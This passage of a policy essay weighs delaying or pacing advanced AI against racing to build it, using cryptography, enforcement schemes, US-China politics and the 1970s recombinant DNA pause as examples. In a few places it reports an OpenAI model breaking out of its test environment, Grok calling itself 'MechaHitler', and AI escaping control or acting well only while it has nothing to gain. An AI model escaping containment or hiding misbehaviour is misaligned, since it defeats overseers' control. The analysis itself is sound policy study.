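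Slow institutions are also a problem for supporters of delay, because governments would probably have to organise the delay. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that if superintelligence comes too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, ordinary regulation may not achieve much either. Supporters can reply that stopping a few companies is simpler than reforming every school, court and hospital, since a government could order a halt in a week but could not retrain a country's teachers that quickly.

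### A pause at today's level

A pause on stronger models would give people time to keep learning from the ones they already have and adjust to them. OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do in 2025 and how most people used it "immense". Employers are still working out how to turn faster coding into finished software. Some of this benefit would disappear if the pause ended with a sudden jump in capabilities.

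Schools show how slow this adjustment can be. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the two largest school districts in the United States were still deciding whether students should use generative AI. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, soon after its release, and lifted the restriction a few months later. In September 2026, the city announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

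Researchers had learned little in those years. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

Using a technology is not enough to understand it. A school district would learn much more from a randomised trial in which only some classes used AI. Researchers could also compare New York and Los Angeles with cities that allow AI in schools, though many students would still use it at home.

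A good trial of AI in schools might take a school year, and researchers would then need several months to analyse the results. By then, students might be using much stronger models. If AI improved more slowly, the results would stay useful for longer, which is a good reason to think a slowdown would help schools adapt. But schools would learn very little from a two-year pause if nobody used it to run trials.

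### Preparing before a capability spreads

Society can also prepare after a dangerous capability first appears but before most people have it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She explains that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Training it in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, but two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

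If the cost of a capability falls tenfold every T years, an attacker with a budget b can afford one that originally cost C after

T × log₁₀(C/b) years.

If a capability first costs $100 million and costs fall tenfold every two years, an attacker with $1 million could afford it after four years, or after two if costs fall tenfold every year. Society's time to adapt would end immediately if someone stole the model or its developer let anyone download it.

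The real buffer may be even shorter. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan compare the best private models with publicly available ones and estimate a gap of a few months at most. The shorter figure is probably more relevant to organised attackers, who can rent powerful computers instead of waiting for a model to run on a laptop.

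Bernardi and colleagues describe how society could use this time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it. People can make harmful uses harder, protect themselves against those uses, or limit the damage afterwards. To deal with AI-assisted attacks on a power grid, for instance, countries could cooperate to catch attackers, engineers could use AI to find and repair flaws, and hospitals could install backup power. Society would then have to measure how well these defences worked and look for new risks.

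Adapting to strong AI takes time. If engineers need 18 months to secure the power grid against a new AI model but attackers get the model after six, the grid is vulnerable for a year. Holding back the model for another year would close the gap, but no delay, however long, would help unless the engineers did the work.

Toner supports limited delays of this kind, and wants companies to predict dangerous capabilities earlier by testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. But she opposes trying to prevent a capability from ever spreading, because as it became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people and would still eventually fail.

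Governments may also waste the time that a delay gives them. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that better defences require legislators, agencies and many local organisations to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking in order to build these defences. Until that happens, governments' weakness at policymaking is a reason to doubt that they would use a delay well.

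Toner says her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control. A model could escape before its release, so people would have to delay development to get more time to prepare for that danger.

### Lessons that carry over to strong AI

Some lessons from weak AI should still apply when AI is much stronger. A hospital with backup power can keep working through a blackout, whoever caused it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and equipment, however clever the AI advising her, so controls on these would remain useful. A student who lets AI write all her essays will probably learn little about writing, even if stronger AI makes the essays better.

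Lessons based on the weaknesses of current models are less reliable. Bank staff might learn to recognise fake voices by their unnatural pauses, but the next model might speak without them. Experience could even make people overconfident. If a company's reviewers catch every serious mistake by a weak model, managers may trust them to check a stronger model whose mistakes the reviewers can't recognise.

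Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will be so careful. After an update in July 2025, the social network X's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, then restored it. Even a more careful company could misjudge a model that behaves well in minor tasks only because it has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

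Kapoor and Narayanan note that in computer security, automated tools have for years been far better than humans at finding some software flaws. Anyone could use these tools, and they became an important part of defence. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to stronger AI. It is a weaker reason to release such AI to everyone, because those tools mainly find flaws, while AI agents can also exploit them and move on to other systems, as some did in the summer of 2026.

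People may also never be able to answer some questions just by using AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computers that have subjective experiences. The median estimate was a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030. Talking to a chatbot every day would not reveal whether it was conscious, since it could imitate a conscious person either way.

The experts leaned slightly towards a moratorium on creating such minds until 2040. Supporters wanted more time to prepare. Opponents worried that a moratorium would delay safety measures and that the first such minds would appear when more was at stake. The survey probably overrepresented people who already considered the issue important, but it shows that experts disagree about what a long wait would achieve, even for a technology that may not exist yet.

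### Post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers developed defences against large quantum computers before anyone had built one. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. These methods, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones.

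Cryptographers had to act before they could learn from a first attack, because spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a rule. If messages must stay secret for x years, switching to new encryption takes y years and a quantum computer will arrive in z years, then secrets are at risk when x + y is greater than z. For example, if medical records must stay private for 25 years, hospitals need 10 years to switch and the computer is 20 years away, spies will be able to read every record they copy before the switch while it should still be private.

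NIST also published the proposed methods and invited people to attack them, so that it could learn from failures before they did much harm. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before many people depended on it.

The standards that NIST published in 2024 include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the shortest step from one point to another is very hard. Both standards gain efficiency by using lattices with extra structure, but that structure might also help an attacker.

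On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The other describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. For example, if n is 1,024, the exponential 2ⁿ has 309 digits, while the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) has 31.

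A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group said in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that it expected the attack to improve, but advised people to continue switching to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

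That week, US officials also urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*

These events are good evidence that people can prepare for a technology before it exists. When officials wanted organisations to abandon their old encryption quickly, the replacement had already been available for two years. Experts were also ready to assess a new attack on it within days.

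But the preparation was incomplete. In 2016, when NIST began its search for cryptography that could resist quantum computers, few people expected AI to discover new attacks on the replacements. The standards also protect only organisations that use them, and officials had to urge a faster switch because not everyone had switched.

NIST had partly prepared for lattices to turn out weak. In 2024 it also published a signature standard that does not use them, and in 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM that relies on different mathematics. Many web browsers combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. Like the precautions Collingridge recommended, these measures make a mistake easier to correct.

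Preparing for strong AI will be harder than preparing for quantum computers. Cryptographers knew from Shor's algorithm exactly which problems a quantum computer would solve, and they could test a replacement by trying to break it. Nobody can predict the effects of strong AI so precisely, or test a new employment law in the same way. Even with these advantages, it took 30 years to get from Shor's discovery to the first standards, and in 2022 the US government set a target of completing most of the switch by 2035. If strong AI is only a few years away, a defence that takes as long to build will be ready in time only if people have already started on it or strong AI is delayed long enough for them to finish.

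## How a real delay differs from an ideal one

A company can stop only its own work, and a government can stop only the companies in its own country. Yet most arguments about the best length of a delay assume that somebody can choose it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits of strong AI. He finds them plausible but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

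### Rivals who keep going

A developer that stops can be overtaken, so how long it can wait depends on its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the same capability. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the leading American laboratories are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A year earlier, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but estimates that catching up would take about a year if the frontier stopped advancing.

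The AI Futures Project's two figures can both be right. A Chinese model may do today what the best American model did six months ago, but a company with fewer chips needs more than six months to make the same progress. At half the leader's speed, it would need a year. Going beyond the frontier is harder still, because a follower that takes the lead can no longer copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier much further.

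Access to chips explains much of the gap between American and Chinese laboratories. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips was the most important factor within American control, and Anthropic attributes Chinese laboratories' lag to a shortage of computing power. Export controls could therefore make a longer pause possible. But Anthropic gains commercially when its rivals lack chips, and tighter controls probably make China less willing to join an agreement.

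Even a short lead could be valuable if a developer spends it at the right time. In Bostrom's two-phase scenario, research on a finished system lowers a starting risk of 50% quickly at first and then slowly. If a pause lasts only until somebody else catches up, that scenario gives these results:

| Who pauses | Time until someone else catches up | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | 3 months | 37% |
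| All American companies | 6 to 12 months | 33% to 28% |
| All American and Chinese companies | 2 years | 25% |

The two-year figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who think a developer in a third country would need about that long. The risk figures apply only to the system researchers worked on during the pause, not to a rival's. A company that uses its lead to delay makes the world safer only if it still launches first, its rivals stop too, or they adopt the safety methods it has found.

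Anthropic is now trying a small version of such a delay. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. A six-week delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead if its rival were three months behind. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though they had fallen the week before.

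### The case for racing

Some people conclude that a nation should not only refuse to wait but try to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace this view to four assumptions:

1. Developers can build strong AI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
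4. A rival is racing already, or probably will.

On these assumptions, two rival nations are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it by giving each nation 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is better whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. So both nations race and get 2 points each, although both could have had 3.

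Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is much more dangerous for the winner than this suggests. A nation that hurries may lose control of its AI, or a small group inside it could use the AI to seize power. Rivals might also start a war to stop the leading nation from finishing. The more certain everyone is that strong AI brings world domination, the more reason a losing nation has to attack before it is too late.

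These dangers can make waiting the better choice. Suppose racing adds a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves the racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2 points on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, while racing against another racer is worth 1. Each nation now does best by copying the other, and should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to wait. If the added risk is 30%, it needs to be at least 87.5% confident that its rival will wait. Below 25%, racing is always better, as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their points only as a ranking, so these percentages are illustrations. Inspections matter because a government that can see what its rival is doing may be confident enough to wait.

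Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and deny that a race is inevitable. They think a nation can influence whether its rival joins a race, through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to strong AI had begun, but that is harder to maintain now. In September 2026 Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this zero-sum view, which it finds common among American policymakers and think tanks. Even if the view is wrong, a government that holds it may race, and its rivals have to plan for that.

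### Secret and military projects

A pause could also push work to places where nobody can check it. Bostrom worries about secret programmes, less scrupulous developers and exemptions for national security. If a government halts its companies but not its armed forces, researchers may move to military projects. He thinks this could bring more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment, and could make a coup easier.

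Secrecy would slow these projects, since they would have no customers to pay for them and could not recruit openly. But people would be less likely to notice when something went wrong. Suppose strong AI from an ordinary company would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that a pause would cut this to 10%, and that a secret project would carry a 40% risk. The pause would then make people safer only if the chance of a secret project finishing first were below one in three.

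Governments can remove the national-security exemption by applying the pause to themselves. But they are least willing to admit inspectors to military sites, and each may suspect the other of keeping a programme there.

### Overhang

If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, the resulting overhang may let developers advance very suddenly when the pause ends. Bostrom argues that this jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to learn from intermediate models. In an extreme case, the pause might last until someone could build superintelligence on an ordinary computer, and nobody could control it.

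Nobody has measured such an effect, because the leading developers have never all paused. If their computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, they will have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. They could then train in one step a model they would otherwise have reached through several smaller ones. The overhang could shorten a two-year delay to a few months and remove the warning signs that might have appeared in intermediate models, though it would not put the developers ahead of where they would have been without the pause.

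The overhang would probably be smaller than this, because investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train better models. A regulator could also limit the size of the first training runs after the pause. Extra computing power can even help, since companies in Gan's model use most of it for safety research. The outcome depends on whether anyone controls the restart. If the pause collapses because one country has cheated, its rivals will probably use every chip they have to catch up.

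Better algorithms are harder to manage than chips. During a pause, a researcher who thinks of a more efficient way to train models can save the idea until the pause ends. Pacing avoids much of this problem, because developers keep building intermediate models and people can learn from each one.

### What enforcement would take

How much surveillance a delay requires depends on what it forbids. At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and train narrow ones, such as voice models, and would use the time to make their models more reliable and help repair critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that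 the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for enforcing a halt. Its main terms are:

- **Government.** The United States and China lead a coalition and sit on the council that runs it. Other powerful states can join the council later.
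- **Training.** Below the ban on runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, any run of more than 10²² needs approval and monitoring. Smaller ones are free.
- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Police and intelligence agencies look for hidden chips by checking supply chains and power use, and by listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors check whether the known chips are running existing models or training new ones.
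- **Research.** Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Countries that stay outside.** Members withhold chips and can impose sanctions. As a last resort, they disrupt projects that threaten to produce superintelligence.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. But someone with 250 chips, worth roughly $8 million, could reach 10²⁴ in three months. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small computer rooms as well as giant data centres.

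Hendrycks's pause would be much easier to police, because the biggest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Policing it would get harder over time because, as Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, or stop people from improving the algorithms. Inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges, but to enforce a ban on research they would have to check what scientists work on and tell one another. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a short pause on the largest runs and much stronger against a ban that lasts for decades.

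Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than if development continues as it is. They also accept that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that new ways of developing AI could weaken it.

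Even an ordinary licensing system could give officials too much power. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, expects that a federal department reviewing frontier models would demand changes to their political output. He predicts "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

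A law could reduce this danger by letting officials block a model only for stated reasons, such as its usefulness for making biological weapons, and by letting companies appeal to a court. Secrecy makes abuse easier to hide, and it is already a problem. In August 2026 the White House said it would not publish its framework for vetting frontier models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

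### Delays that never end or come too early

Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. Governments could postpone the launch each time its date arrived, like a swimmer who dreads cold water and keeps putting off the plunge. Even with sensible planning, the delay could become permanent if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, so the danger is greatest with a single dominant developer or a strict worldwide ban.

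Waiting can still be worthwhile if there is a small chance that the delay becomes permanent. In the earlier example where risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait raises expected lifespan from 700 years to about 910. If the wait became permanent, people would have only their 40 remaining years. Waiting would still be better than an immediate launch unless the chance of permanence exceeded about 24%. When the starting risk is lower, waiting gains less, so a smaller chance of permanence outweighs the gain. Legislators can make a permanent moratorium less likely by having it expire unless they vote to renew it, but then it may expire before the research is done.

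A pause that comes too early may achieve so little that people refuse a later pause that would have helped. Bostrom adds that if nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave warnings can lose credibility.

Events since 2023 offer mild reassurance that an ignored warning need not discredit later ones. The leading laboratories ignored the open letter and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later several of their leaders asked for a slower pace. A real pause might have done more damage to the case for delay than the ignored letter. If Amodei is right that researchers could not have used the time well in 2023, companies would have lost six months of work for little benefit and would probably have resisted the next request more strongly.

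### Three designs

Bostrom compares three ways to organise a pause, which differ in how long they can last and what can go wrong:

| | Front-runner spends its lead | National moratorium | International ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it ends | A rival catches up | The government lifts it | Member states lift it, or it collapses |
| New powers needed | None | A national regulator | Inspections in every member state |
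| Main dangers | It is too short | Work moves abroad or into the military | It becomes permanent or oppressive, or members cheat |

Bostrom finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends on its own. If the evidence of danger is clear enough, the next company might also agree to stop. But such a pause works badly in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Bostrom notes that it is now unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

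A national moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks officials who adopt one for technical reasons can lift it when those reasons no longer apply, but politicians may be afraid to lift one that results from a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow any system that meets a safety standard. In theory this is better than a ban, but the standard would be hard to write because nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI has the right aims.

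A worldwide ban could stop military projects as well as companies, so it avoids some of the problems of a national one. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Such a pause is probably much easier to verify than the rules in the draft agreement, because inspectors can recognise an idle data centre by its low power use, but at a busy one they have to work out what it is computing.

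The best design depends mostly on how much time safety research needs. If a few months are enough, the front-runner can provide them on its own. If researchers need a year or two, China and the United States probably have to stop together. If they need decades, as Scher and colleagues think they might, a ban has to cover every country. Many people find that politically unrealistic. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which China and the United States agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, fasterplease calls its premise absurd.

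### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff in the same way. The evaluators would let companies check that their rivals were keeping a promise to slow down, but would not slow development themselves.

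Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which might include a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the dangers fall on everyone, so a body with wider membership should have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be more legitimate, but probably slower to set up.

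In November, Amodei added five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. They submit to testing and auditing.
3. They admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. thezvi agrees with both but worries that a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He also says that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

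Under the speed limit, the most concrete proposal, a company could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day version almost worthless. He had already compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop, and he now thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50.

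He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations of models to reach the level he fears. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delays would be shorter, because older models could continue the research. Amodei's legal version could therefore slow AI substantially, but it might also use up the whole American lead of six to 12 months. It would be much safer if China slowed down too.

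Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build strong AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believes developers can make it safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with Hendrycks is mainly about feasibility. Otherwise, he needs much better evidence that companies can build strong AI safely.

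### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, and customers could regard a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But he also wants companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers catch up, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

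On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

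The companies' motives are a reasonable concern. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the two companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Le Pogam thinks rules that only rich laboratories can afford to follow would keep newcomers out. Zuckerberg, whose own company is one of the few that might build superintelligence, has argued that it shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development*.

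A company can avoid most of the legal risk by slowing down alone, as Anthropic did with its next model, but then it bears the whole commercial loss. A law that made every company wait would spread the loss among them without relying on a private agreement. It would also let elected politicians, rather than the companies, decide how long customers should wait.

### What Washington and Beijing want

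The US government opposes a general slowdown but has been willing to stop particular models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. In July, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, Trump suggested he might add more controls, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*.

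On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. These four layers of control could make development more careful, but they don't limit how fast it proceeds.

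Congress may go further. Before the November elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, plan more legislation. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, called for a pause on frontier development during his campaign and wants an agency that can order one.

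However, a power to block releases would not slow development itself, and because of China, Trump still refuses to slow it, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the American calls for a slowdown by saying that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to discuss accidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*), and Amodei has praised White House steps towards an incident hotline. A hotline wouldn't delay strong AI, but it could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. A joint pause would require much more trust, or inspections that reduce the need for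 it. If inspectors could confirm that China had stopped its largest training runs, Trump's main reason for refusing to stop America's would no longer apply.

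## What earlier delays of technology cost and gained

Four past delays of technologies that people feared help to test the claims that waiting only does harm and that waiting brings safer methods. Two stopped research: a pause on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and 1975, and a US funding pause from 2014 to 2017 on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The other two kept vitamin A-enriched rice and German nuclear power out of use.

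### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. They can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so another biologist feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer genes among people. Berg's group gave up the experiment.

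By 1973 recombining DNA had become much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments, as Peterson (2010) describes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. One company sold enzymes for cutting DNA on the understanding that buyers would not use them for the postponed work.

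The pause was meant to last until a conference could assess the dangers. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and at first they could not agree. According to Peterson, Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the safety rules to it. This meant the scientists no longer had to choose between allowing every experiment and banning them all.

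The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wear laboratory coats and do not eat at the bench, while those at the highest work behind air locks, shower on the way out, and filter or burn the exhaust air. Most experiments could resume under these rules, but a few, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, stayed on hold.

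The conference also promoted the new idea of using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, required such bacteria for some experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the middle of three biological safety levels required strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* dates the first strain built for this purpose, χ1776, to 1977. It depended on nutrients that researchers had to supply, and it could not colonise the gut. Researchers later replaced it with strains that were easier to work with, according to *Safety by design*.

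The pause itself therefore produced rules and a plan, but the safer, weakened bacteria came two years later, when most of the research had already resumed. This favours a short pause followed by a cautious restart over a long halt. The bacteria also eased a version of Collingridge's dilemma. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the conference, asking how anyone could learn the real danger "without experimenting". The weakened bacteria let researchers do those experiments with much less risk.

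The seven-month pause slowed progress only briefly, but some researchers lost more through caution than others. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz gave up the chance to be the first to clone a gene. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who used materials that seemed less dangerous, became the legal inventors of the technique. Both signed the call for a moratorium, and Stanford applied for a patent on their work while the moratorium was in force.

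The race continued under the new rules. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, copied a rat insulin gene with a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results after discovering the breach but eventually destroyed them. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the strictest rules by building an insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells. This method was also safer by the reasoning behind the rules, because a synthetic gene carried no unknown DNA.

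The feared dangers turned out to be very small. Berg and Singer report that scientists did millions of experiments over the next twenty years without incident, and the NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. So the pause probably prevented no disaster. Its main benefit may have been to help avert legislation, since legislators proposed many restrictions but passed none. Berg and Singer credit the scientists' caution, but both helped organise the conference, and nobody knows what legislators would have done if the scientists had been less cautious.

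### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization figures that a lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. Scientists made the first version in 1999, but no country approved it for farming until the Philippines did in 2021, according to *From Golden Rice to Golden Diets*.

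Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India lost by delaying approval of Golden Rice. They treated approval as a real option, a decision that a government can postpone but cannot easily undo. A government may sensibly postpone such a decision even if the expected benefits are somewhat larger than the expected costs, because it may learn something that changes its mind. From the length of the delay, they calculated that the perceived costs of approval must have been at least about $199 million a year for a decade to justify waiting. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over the same decade.

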